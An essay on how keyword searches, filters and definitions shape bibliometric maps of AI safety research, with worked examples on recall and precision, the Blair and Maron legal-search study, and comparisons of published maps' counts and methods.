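# How keyword searches distort maps of AI safety research, and how to estimate what they miss

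## What a literature map is and why its recall is hard to know

A literature map is a study that collects the papers of a research field and reports their number, topics, authors, places or links. Its makers seldom read the papers closely. They work from titles, abstracts and reference lists, so they can cover thousands of papers, while an ordinary review covers dozens. Literature mapping is part of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which has grown quickly. *Implicit reporting standards in bibliometric research* (Stephen, Schniedermann et al., 2025) cites a count of around 800 bibliometric publications in 2000–2004 and over 10,000 in 2015–2019.

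People mostly use a literature map to see which parts of a field get a lot of research and which get little. But an empty category could mean either that nobody works on the subject or that the search missed the people who do.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes AI safety research as including theoretical work on aligning advanced AI with human interests, technical work on making models robust and understanding their inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, and proposals for governing AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, but many researchers in the field reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

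Most maps of this field start from a list of search terms. The search misses papers that lack those terms, and the makers of the map have no direct way of noticing the omissions.

### The four steps

Map makers choose a corpus, write a query, filter the results, and then count and group what is left. Petersen, Feldt and colleagues (2008) illustrate this process in *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* with their own map of research on variability in software product lines, meaning how related programs built from common parts differ. They also use another team's map of research on object-oriented design, a style of programming.

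The corpus is the set of documents that a search can reach. It may be a large database or the proceedings of a handful of conferences. The object-oriented design team took results from all the relevant computer science databases, whereas Petersen and colleagues used only journal articles and the two main conferences on product lines. Researchers often choose a corpus for convenience. In *Bibliometric Methods in Management and Organization*, Župič and Čater (2015) examined 81 bibliometric studies in management research and found that 69% used the same source, the social science index of the Web of Science database.

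The query is the set of search terms and the AND/OR rules that join them, with OR widening the search and AND narrowing it. For the product line map, a paper had to contain "software", at least one of "product line", "product family" and "system family", and either "variability" or "variation". The search would have missed a paper that used the term "configurable systems" throughout and never mentioned product lines or families.

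Keyword searches also return irrelevant papers. In AI, for example, "alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two images. Most mapmakers therefore add a filter that keeps or drops each paper found. Petersen and colleagues dropped papers whose abstracts mentioned variability only in the introductory sentences. A person, a trained classifier or a language model can do the filtering. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched conference papers for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, passed every match to a language model, and kept 6,442 papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model instead of a keyword search, having it read the title and abstract of all 69,290 conference papers.

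Finally, the makers sort the remaining papers by year, venue or type of research and report how many fall into each category. Readers see only the results of this step, which leave out any paper lost earlier.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a search did, and both depend on which papers are relevant. A paper is relevant if it meets the map's stated definition of the field, whether or not the search found it. For example, an invented corpus might contain 10,000 papers, 200 of them relevant, and a search might return 100 papers.

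| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed | 120 | 9,780 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant:

precision = relevant papers found ÷ all papers found = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of all relevant papers that the search found:

recall = relevant papers found ÷ all relevant papers = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%

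Raising either recall or precision tends to lower the other. If the makers drop one required term and the looser query returns 600 papers, 150 of them relevant, recall rises to 75% and precision falls to 25%. The search now looks much worse to someone reading the results, because three in four papers are irrelevant, even though it found nearly twice as many relevant ones.

Precision is easy to check because it depends only on the papers the search found. Someone who reads half of the 100 papers found and counts the relevant ones can usually estimate it to within about ten points. Recall also depends on the relevant papers the search missed, which nobody has counted. The map's makers know the top row of the table and may know that the bottom row contains 9,900 papers, but they don't know that 120 of those are relevant.

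Reading a random hundred of the papers the search did not return would take about a day and reveal little about its recall. In the example, only 1.2% of those papers are relevant, so the sample would contain one or two relevant papers on average and has roughly a 30% chance of containing none. If the reader found exactly one, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 missed relevant papers to about 540, which puts recall between 13% and 97%. Better methods include testing a search against papers already known to be relevant and comparing the overlap of several searches, but each needs assumptions or information from outside the search.

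### What the lawyers believed and what Blair and Maron measured

The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, which tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of every document and let users combine words with AND and OR. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a corporate lawsuit. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, identified it as a $237 million suit over the building of the San Francisco area's BART transit system.

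The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries and sent back the documents they found. The lawyer marked each document vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching any number of times. A search ended only when the lawyer declared in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that level as the minimum they needed to defend the case.

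Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their procedure. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% across searches.

To measure recall, the two researchers had to find relevant documents that the lawyers had never seen. Random sampling from the whole collection was impractical because relevant documents were so rare. Blair put them at 100 to 200 for most requests, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the collection, and a random sample tried as a control turned up no missed documents. So the researchers looked for documents that nearly matched the original queries. If a lawyer had accepted the results for A AND B AND C AND D, they examined documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then those with A, B and D but not C, and so on, and they also added synonyms. They drew random samples from these sets and gave them to the lawyers, who did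 not know whether they were judging their own results or the researchers' samples.

Relevant documents outside those neighbouring sets were not counted, so 20% is an upper estimate. Blair and Maron wrote that they might not have found even half of what the lawyers had missed.

Nobody noticed how much the search had missed because about four out of five documents that reached the lawyers were useful, and the lawyers took this as a sign that the search was thorough. Blair recalls that the information scientist Don Swanson had already described this mistake in 1960 and called it the "fallacy of abundance": finding plenty on a subject creates the impression that little remains hidden. Carelessness does not explain the mistake, since no document moved from relevant to irrelevant or the other way when the researchers slipped the same documents back to the lawyers weeks later. The paralegals' searching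 did not seem to be the problem either. When a lawyer searched again for five of the requests, recall averaged 15.2%, compared with the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few requests.

The searches missed relevant documents because people used different words for the same thing. For one request the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the queries used "accident" with the relevant proper names. People who blamed somebody for the event called it an accident, but those who might have been at fault preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. Another request began with 3 key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents. One device, the "trap correction", was also called the "wire warp", the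 "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Tracing that device's names took more than 40 hours at the terminal, and the researchers stopped because they ran out of time.

The AND rule lowered recall further. Some single words retrieved over 10,000 documents, so the searchers added terms until there were few enough results to read, and queries joining four or five terms were not uncommon. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a searcher thinks of a given word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. One such word finds 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the relevant documents. Five words joined by AND find 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or 2.8%. This estimate is too low because it treats the words as independent, when words on one subject tend to occur together, but adding a term with AND can still only remove documents.

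The study is more credible because its result was unwelcome to nearly everyone involved. IBM was selling STAIRS to law firms and, according to Blair, claimed recall of 80–90% from internal tests. The company that had commissioned the study had other lawsuits pending and wanted its opponents to think its document system was formidable. The best-known critic, the computer scientist Gerard Salton, argued that such recall was typical of working systems and even rather good, but he did not dispute the figure.

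The 20% figure should not be applied to maps of research, because researchers write abstracts so that strangers can find them and have every reason to use the standard terms, while engineers don't write memos for that purpose. Critics of the study similarly expected the more regular language of court opinions to give better recall, but a later test by Dabney found the same poor results there. That is some reason to doubt that formal prose solves the problem, though court opinions are not abstracts either. The gap between believed and measured recall does carry over. Experts who knew their subject, searched as many times as they wanted and read the results carefully were still wrong about their recall by a factor of nearly four.

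### Four reasons why a paper may be absent

Every document the lawyers missed was in the database, and the lawyers decided what was relevant, so their queries caused all the misses. A literature map can also miss papers at other stages.

A literature map may miss a paper because it lies outside the corpus. For example, a report published only on a company's website is not in any conference proceedings, so no keyword search of proceedings will find it. A paper in the corpus can also be missed because the query does not match it, as when the paper uses "specification gaming" and the search terms include only "reward hacking" (both describe an AI system that satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose). Even if the query matches, a filter may drop the paper, for instance because a language model judged the abstract to be about something else. Silva and Oduro told their first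 screening model to keep papers when unsure, since a later step could remove a paper wrongly kept but could not recover one wrongly dropped.

These losses are failures of recall, and they multiply. If the corpus holds 80% of the relevant papers, the query matches 70% of those, and the filter keeps 90% of what the query matched, then

recall = 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 50%

No single step looks alarming, but together they lose half the field. Unlike the calculation for the lawyers' five-word query, this one doesn't assume independence, because each percentage applies only to the papers left after the previous step. It also shows why testing only the query can make a map look more complete than it is. A query that matches 95% of the relevant papers in a database still misses every paper the database doesn't contain. A count of papers at ten conferences may be complete for those conferences, but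 it is an undercount if someone reads it as the size of the field.

The remaining reason a paper may be missing is that the map's definition excludes it. This is not a failure of recall, and adding keywords to the search would not fix it. For example, a study showing that a face analysis system makes more errors on darker-skinned women is AI safety research by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account. Silva and Oduro's map puts such work under AI ethics because it uses the narrow definition that governs AI companies' safety policies. They criticise that definition and adopted it to measure what it leaves out. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which would exclude research on users who deliberately trick a model into giving dangerous instructions.

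In practice, it can be hard to tell a narrow definition from a faulty filter. If the stated definition is vague, two careful people may disagree about whether a paper meets it. Nobody can then say whether the filter made a mistake, so its recall is indefinite too.

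## How published maps of AI safety research were built and how far they disagree

At least eight groups have mapped AI safety research since 2020. Their totals range from 383 papers to roughly 56,000, and their estimates of safety's share of AI research range from under 1% to 8.3%. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the groups defined safety research, but they also searched different corpora over different years, and their searches missed different relevant papers and included different irrelevant ones.

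### Maps that start from search phrases

One of the earliest maps, now mostly of historical interest, is *AI safety* by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) of the University of Zagreb. They wrote thirteen queries, most of them for a single topic such as fairness, reward hacking or AI policy. They adjusted the queries on Scopus, a large commercial database of academic work, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Then they ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar, for papers from 1985 to 2019.

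They defined the field broadly, including AI ethics and AI policy as well as technical work on stating a system's purpose correctly, making it withstand disturbances, and monitoring it while it runs. But they tuned their queries for precision and had no measure of recall, and they left out topics such as verifiability because no query for them gave clean enough results. They found strong growth from 2015, driven above all by research on explaining what AI systems do, and very little research on AI policy before 2018.

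One of the thirteen queries was "AI safety" OR "safe AI". Five years later, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) used only that query for *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of Scopus records up to June 2025 and found 608 documents, 38 of them from 2020 and 198 from 2024. They describe AI safety broadly, as a field that includes ethics and governance, but their map includes only papers matched by one of the two phrases, so it mostly shows which researchers call their work AI safety.

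Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, instead combined a loose query with a strict human filter. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "operate". On 1 November 2023 this query returned 2,666 papers from Web of Science and Scopus. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. The two researchers then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or were too closely tied to one application. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

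Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know which risks their 383 papers address. They don't present 383 as the size of the field, and it shouldn't be read that way. The largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers, and only a few discuss existential risk directly. From this they argue that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety and that it is wrong to equate it with preventing extinction. The work on present-day failures clearly exists, but its share of the field is less certain, since a search for words beginning with "robust" will return many robustness papers.

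### From citation clusters to a trained classifier

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a map of science that groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used keywords only to decide which of these clusters to look at. They listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half the papers were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then checked a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and kept the 8 clusters in which at least 40% of the papers looked relevant.

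The method's advantage is that it can include a paper with none of the keywords if citations group it with papers that have them. The eight clusters held 15,197 papers on three subjects: robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (getting a system to infer from people what it should aim for). CSET's AI clusters together held over 1.9 million papers, so the safety papers made up less than 1%.

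Clusters also include papers that don't belong. Toner and Acharya estimated the relevant share of each cluster they counted, from about 60% to 96%, and multiplying those shares by the cluster sizes gives about 12,500 relevant papers. This total leaves out relevant papers in other clusters. One excluded cluster of 1,268 papers contained books about superintelligence and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out much of the field's technical agenda and is among the best known in AI safety. Toner and Acharya described this cluster in an appendix but left it out of the total because it was not mainly technical research on one of their three subjects.

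CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) produces the largest of the current maps. Its staff wrote a definition of AI safety research, labelled articles by it, and then trained a classifier to label the English-language AI articles in ETO's collection the same way.

ETO's definition of AI safety research is the most detailed that any of these groups has published. It covers research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. Safety must be the main subject, so a short impact statement at the end of a paper on something else is not enough. When developers don't say what they intend, ETO assumes that they intend nothing a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under this assumption, illegal discrimination by a credit-scoring system is a malfunction, and research on preventing it counts as safety research. Side effects must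 follow directly from what a system does, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments does not qualify.

These rules normally include work on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring, testing and even the training of users. They normally exclude arguments about what fairness means, most research on protecting privacy in machine learning, research agendas, and studies of AI safety research itself. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify. ETO calls the definition broad by design, and it is, but it isn't broader than the others in every respect, since Silva and Oduro's narrow definition includes papers on policy and forecasting. The rule against research agendas would also seem to exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* again.

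The first edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, estimated that the field produced about 30,000 articles in 2017–2022, or 2% of AI research. The 2% is rough, since ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million AI articles for the same years, which makes the share 2.5%. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, again about 2% of AI research, and growth of 312% over the period.

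ETO has since moved the window to 2019–2024. Its country table lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies a total of around 2 million articles. Safety's share of that total is a little under 3%.

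The two latest editions give inconsistent counts of American articles. In the earlier one, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or some 13,500, had American authors. The newer window drops 2018 and adds 2024, a much bigger year, so the American count should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700. A change in American research can't have caused the drop. ETO says the update used more accurate data about authors' affiliations, which is the likely explanation, but a reader comparing the two editions could easily conclude that the United States was falling behind.

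ETO also ranks countries differently from Azmi and colleagues, who searched for two phrases. They put Britain second, with 19% of documents, and China fourth, with 8%. ETO's latest table puts China second, with 12%, and Britain fourth, with 4%. A plausible reason is that British researchers use the label "AI safety" more often, while Chinese researchers do a lot of work that fits ETO's definition without using the label. Toner and Acharya's clusters offer some support, since they showed Chinese output growing rapidly in robustness, where authors rarely need the phrase.

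### Maps of conference papers

AI researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences, and three recent maps cover only these conferences. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, though the 2025 proceedings of two of the biggest were not yet available. They used keywords to narrow the collection to 11,831 papers, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to narrow it to 6,442.

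The instructions to the model described AI safety as the technical challenge of making advanced AI robust, reliable and true to its intended behaviour. Roytburg and Miller then sorted the papers by keyword and found 2,874 that matched only safety terms (2.8% of the collection), 2,959 that matched only ethics terms, and 609 that matched both. They were more interested in who works with whom than in the size of the field, and their main finding is that about 83% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics.

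A tracker published in 2026 used a DeepSeek model instead of a keyword search. The model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and put each into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics, or general work on capabilities. It classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

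Silva and Oduro (November 2026) used the same approach on 69,290 papers from ten conferences: the three above, four more on AI and language, and three on ethics and society. They count research as safety only if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classify general work on reliability separately. A first pass marked 3,172 papers as safety. A second, more detailed pass removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182, or 3.1% of all the papers. The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers).

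Even under this definition, most of the papers are not about catastrophe. Interpretability makes up 35% of them. Four topics closer to the fears that motivate the definition (controlling untrusted AI, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk) together account for 28 papers in six years.

These conference maps also show that searching for the field's own name finds few papers. Azmi and colleagues found 17 documents in the main NeurIPS proceedings over the whole period using their two phrases. The tracker found 1,329 safety papers at its three conferences between 2019 and 2025.

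| Map | Corpus and years | How the makers chose papers | What counts as safety | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar; 1985–2019 | Thirteen queries tuned to about 90% precision | Technical safety, ethics and policy | Strong growth from 2015 |
| Toner and Acharya | CSET's citation clusters, as of 2021 | Keywords to pick clusters, then human screening | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | 15,197 papers, under 1% of AI research |
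| ETO | English-language AI articles; 2018–2023, later 2019–2024 | Classifier trained to imitate staff judgements | Systems working as intended with few side effects | About 45,000 articles, about 2%; later about 56,000 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Web of Science, Scopus; up to November 2023 | One loose query, citations, then human reading | Papers that state a need for safe AI | 383 papers, chosen for close study |
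| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus; 1995 to June 2025 | Two phrases | In practice, papers carrying either phrase | 608 documents |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences; 2020–2025 | 216 keywords, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | Robust, reliable, intended behaviour | 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 (2.8%) safety only |
| Three-conference tracker | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS; 2019–2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash on every abstract | Advanced systems and misalignment | 2,328 papers (4.2%); 8.3% in 2026 |
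| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences; 2020–2025 | Two DeepSeek V4.1 models, in two passes | Misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophe | 2,182 papers (3.1%); 6.4% in 2025 |

### Why a broad definition can give a smaller share

ETO's definition is much broader than Silva and Oduro's, yet ETO puts safety at about 2% of AI research and they put it at 6.4% in 2025. The two figures don't conflict, because they are shares of different totals.

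ETO calculates safety's share of all English-language AI research, including articles that apply existing methods to hospital scans or crop yields. Few of those articles concern safety under any definition, and few appear at ICLR. Suppose that in one year there are 20,000 papers at the big conferences and 300,000 elsewhere. A narrow definition of safety fits 6% of the conference papers, while a broad one fits 10% of the conference papers and 1.5% of the rest. A map that applies the narrow definition only to conferences would include 1,200 safety papers, a share of 6%. A map that applies the broad definition to everything would include 2,000 papers from conferences and 4,500 from elsewhere, or about 2% of the total. The broad map would include more than five times as many safety papers but show a share about one third as large.

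The real figures follow a similar pattern. ETO's latest edition implies about 26 times as many safety articles as Silva and Oduro confirmed, but its total number of articles is also about 29 times as large as theirs. Safety's share is therefore just under 3% in ETO's edition and just over 3% in Silva and Oduro's data.

The years covered matter at least as much. Safety's share at the conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, while ETO's 2% only covers papers through 2023. Silva and Oduro's counts for 2020–2023 add up to 320 of 34,617 papers, or 0.9%, so the broad definition gives about twice the share over roughly the same period. Comparing 2% directly with 6.4% mixes the difference in definition with a difference in denominator and two years of very fast growth.

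So neither percentage measures how much of the effort in AI goes into safety, which is what people usually want to know. The conference share is closer to the share of effort among researchers at the leading edge, while ETO's is closer to the share among everyone who publishes on AI. ETO's total is still the larger count of papers.

### Two maps that agree

The tracker agrees closely with Silva and Oduro's map. Their respective shares are 0.7% and 0.5% for 2020, 1.5% each for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. Their headline figures, 4.2% and 3.1%, differ mainly because the tracker includes 2026. The tracker's share for 2020–2025 is 3.2%.

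This would be strong evidence if the two maps were independent, but they classify mostly the same abstracts, since 59% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's map come from the tracker's three conferences. Both maps also use four classes with nearly the same names and boundaries, and both rely on closely related DeepSeek models. If those models tend to mistake some kind of paper for safety research, both counts contain the same error. The agreement does show that the procedure gives stable results and that adding the language and ethics conferences changes the share very little, but it can't show that the shared definition is sensible or that the models apply it correctly.

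Silva and Oduro ran part of their sample through Google's Gemma, a model from another family. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of all papers as safety or ethics, against 12.1% for DeepSeek's models, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of those models. But Gemma worked from the same instructions, so a fault in them would have affected both results.

The two maps agree less on individual topics than on totals. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make a model fail) and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to expose bad behaviour). Silva and Oduro's map has 127 and 422 respectively. Together, the two topics make up 25% of the safety papers in each map. The models seem to have identified the same combined area but divided it differently between the two topics. A reader who wants to know whether red-teaming is neglected will get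 a different impression from each map.

### The same papers under two definitions

All the comparisons so far are between totals, which can match by accident. For instance, Roytburg and Miller's safety share of 2.8% is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, but the two maps may still hold mostly different papers.

Silva and Oduro searched their own corpus for the 5,446 papers in the earlier map that came from conferences they also covered, matching by title, conference and year. They found 4,317 (79%) and checked which class each had received in their own first pass.

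The maps largely agree on which papers are about ethics, but much less on which are about safety. Of the 2,091 papers classed as ethics in the earlier map, 81.1% were also classed as ethics in the later one. Of the 1,882 classed as safety in the earlier map, only 27.3% were classed as safety in the later one, while 31.0% were classed as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Roytburg and Miller's map also contains 344 papers on explainability, 19.2% of which were classed as safety in the later map. Agreement varied widely by conference. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, 96.6% of the earlier map's papers were classed as ethics or safety in the later one, compared with 37.3% at NeurIPS.

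The papers that moved to reliability did so because the two maps define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety for any system. Silva and Oduro count only work on highly capable systems as safety and keep general reliability separate, because otherwise any improvement in accuracy under unusual conditions could count as progress on safety. Both sides would probably agree on what each of these roughly 580 papers says and still classify it differently. Counting the reliability class as safety, as the broader definition does, raises the overlap from 27% to 58%.

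The 600 or so papers that moved to general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva and Oduro say that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that make a system cautious about actions it has little data on. If that is right, the earlier filter made mistakes by its own standard, because the model was instructed to judge a paper by its main topic and not its keywords. But when Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of the filter's decisions by hand, two annotators agreed with it over 90% of the time, which suggests that many of the disputed papers do fit the broader definition. Nobody has had a third party read the disputed papers. The difference in definition therefore explains why at least 31% of the earlier map's safety papers left the class, and perhaps twice that share.

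The comparison starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it can't directly show which ones their keywords missed, but the published figures allow a rough check. About 680 of the matched papers fell in Silva and Oduro's safety class. If the unmatched papers included safety papers at the same rate, the total would be about 855. Silva and Oduro's stricter second pass confirmed 900 safety papers for 2020–2024 alone. Roytburg and Miller's map covers nine of the same ten conferences in those years, plus some of 2025, and uses a wider definition, so it should include nearly all of those 900. Some are almost certainly missing, and the difference in definition can't explain why.

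## How the choice of search terms creates blind spots

Roytburg and Miller's map seems to lack some safety papers that it should contain, perhaps partly because of its keyword list. The safety terms printed in their appendix include "AI robustness" and "adversarial testing" but not "adversarial examples", "adversarial attack" or "adversarial robustness", the usual terms in research on inputs designed to make a model fail. If an abstract on that subject contained none of the other keywords, the language model never evaluated it. Roytburg and Miller report using 114 safety keywords but print only about 80, so readers can't check whether the full list included these terms.

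A missing search term is the simplest cause of a blind spot. A listed term can also distort the map if another field uses it differently or if the query requires a second term that many relevant papers don't contain.

### Different words for the same thing

AI safety researchers have several overlapping names for what happens when a system earns a high score while defeating the purpose of the scoring. Three teams' search lists each omit a name that another list includes. Juric and colleagues searched for "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming", but not "specification gaming". Toner and Acharya used "wireheading" and "specification gaming" but not "reward hacking". Roytburg and Miller's printed list has "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" but not "wireheading".

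People choose different words for the same thing more often than they expect. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied why newcomers struggled with computer systems that responded only to the right word. They asked people to name or describe things from five domains, including corrections to a typed page, second-hand goods and main-course recipes. In every domain, the chance that two people favoured the same word was below 20%. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word for each item would therefore fail on 80–90% of first attempts in many common situations.

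Agreement was among the lowest for typing corrections. The researchers asked 48 secretarial and high school students to tell another typist what corrections to make, and two students used the same main verb for the same correction only 8% of the time. Each student described every kind of correction twice and used the same verb both times in only 34% of cases. Expertise did not make people's word choices more uniform. Eight cooking teachers used 303 different keywords for 188 recipes, while eight novices used 252 and eight home cooks with intermediate experience used 220.

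Researchers agree on terms far more than 20% of the time, because they read each other's papers and copy each other's terms. The 20% figure describes people naming things spontaneously, so it shouldn't be applied to abstracts. It is most relevant when a topic is new and several groups are naming it at once.

Makers of literature maps also have to list the names other people use, and most of us are bad at that too. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) told 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective American college, that they had 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". Participants could look at a sample of the posts and were asked to list keywords that would select the ones about Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, and exclude the rest. The median list had 8 words. Together the lists contained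 149 different words, 66% of which came from only one person. In a second version about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, the figure was 59%. No two people produced the same list.

Some of this disagreement is noise. The words students suggested for Obamacare included "great", "north" and "big", which would be little use in a search, and a word that only one person in 43 suggests is often a poor one. So the 66% overstates how many useful terms each student forgot. But King and colleagues point out that nearly all the words are easy to connect with the subject once one sees them, so people can fail to think of terms they would recognise as good. The researchers relate this to a known effect in memory research, in which seeing one word from a set helps people recall others, but seeing several makes it harder to recall the rest. Someone who has just written down "reward hacking" and "specification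 gaming" may therefore find it harder to think of "wireheading".

The published lists of safety search terms also overlap little, even though the people who compiled them knew the field and worked from surveys. Toner and Acharya's list has 23 distinct terms, counting three spellings of "fail-safe" as one. Only six of these are also in Roytburg and Miller's printed safety list, or eight counting near matches such as "AI alignment" and "AI alignment research". Roytburg and Miller drew their terms from surveys built around the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but their printed list omits two of those problems, safe exploration and negative side effects.

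An author's choice of term often goes with their opinions, so a search for one term can miss some views more than others. King and colleagues note that supporters of "gay marriage" now often call it "marriage equality". They also ran each student's Boston list as a search and measured how positive or negative the resulting posts were. Some lists returned very negative posts overall and others fairly positive ones, because posts about the attack and posts about the city's community spirit used different words. Similarly, a search for "AI safety" will tend to find people who identify with that label, while a search for "responsible AI" will find a different group working partly on the same problems.

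### The same word for different things

Juric and colleagues searched for interpretability papers with the query ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence". They searched all fields of the database record, which on Scopus include the journal's name and the reference list. A paper could therefore match the second half of the query by citing one article from a journal with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

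The search term "interpretability" probably brought in a good deal of older work on fuzzy systems and expert systems. Fuzzy systems reason with loosely defined rules, such as "if the room is warm, slow the heater a little", and expert systems apply rules taken from human specialists. Researchers in both areas have long cared about whether people can read the rules, which they call interpretability, but most of them were not writing about AI safety.

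The results fit this explanation. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the map's technical safety papers than any other journal (249), and *Applied Soft Computing*, which regularly publishes fuzzy systems research, came fifth with 154. Among the papers' keywords, "fuzzy systems" appeared 929 times, "genetic algorithms" 738 times and "knowledge based systems" 636 times. Juric and colleagues concluded that fuzzy and knowledge-based systems seemed to be gaining popularity as supplements to deep learning. It seems more likely that the query picked up a literature that already existed. Breaking the keywords down by query or by year would settle the matter, but they don't do this.

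Their precision check couldn't have caught this, because a paper on readable fuzzy rules is about interpretability, and anyone sampling the query's results would mark it as relevant. Counting some of this work is also defensible. Toner and Acharya included a cluster of 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks and judged 79% of them relevant. But a map that includes the older rule-based literature shouldn't present its methods as a new trend in safety research.

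Roytburg and Miller's list has the same problem in a cruder form. It includes the bare words "testing" and "validation", which appear in all kinds of machine learning abstracts, as well as "phase transitions", a term from physics, and "model organism", a term from biology. They tested their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers. The safety keywords matched 68 of the safety papers (91%), but also 41% of the other papers, so they added a language model as a second filter.

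The 91% is the only recall figure for any of these keyword-based maps, and it mostly shows that the keywords work for the part of the field they came from. The 75 safety papers in the test came from the reference lists of the same surveys that supplied the keywords, and papers that a survey cites tend to share its vocabulary. Testing the keywords on papers gathered another way could give a much lower figure.

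### Conditions joined with AND

Researchers usually handle an ambiguous search term by requiring other terms with it. To find papers on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values, Juric and colleagues searched for ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics". The added terms exclude most management papers that use "value alignment" to mean the fit between an employee's values and the firm's. But requiring "ethics" also excludes papers by AI researchers who treat alignment as an engineering problem and never mention ethics.

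One of those is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike and colleagues (2018), which Juric and colleagues count among the most interesting current work on the subject. It meets the first condition because its abstract contains the phrase "agent alignment problem", but it fails the other two because it contains neither "artificial" nor "ethics".

The query for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it or shut it down, required "AI", "risk", and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". Juric and colleagues' own reference for this topic is *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues that introduced the idea. Its abstract contains "AI" and "corrigibility" but not "risk", so a search of titles and abstracts would miss it.

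Juric and colleagues searched all fields, including reference lists, so they probably missed fewer papers than these examples suggest. Papers on corrigibility tend to cite something with "risk" in its title, and a paper on value alignment could match the query by citing an article from *Ethics and Information Technology*. But selecting papers partly by what they cite favours authors who read philosophy. Searching all fields also helps only when the database holds a paper's reference list. The privacy query did not have this benefit because they restricted it to titles, abstracts and keywords.

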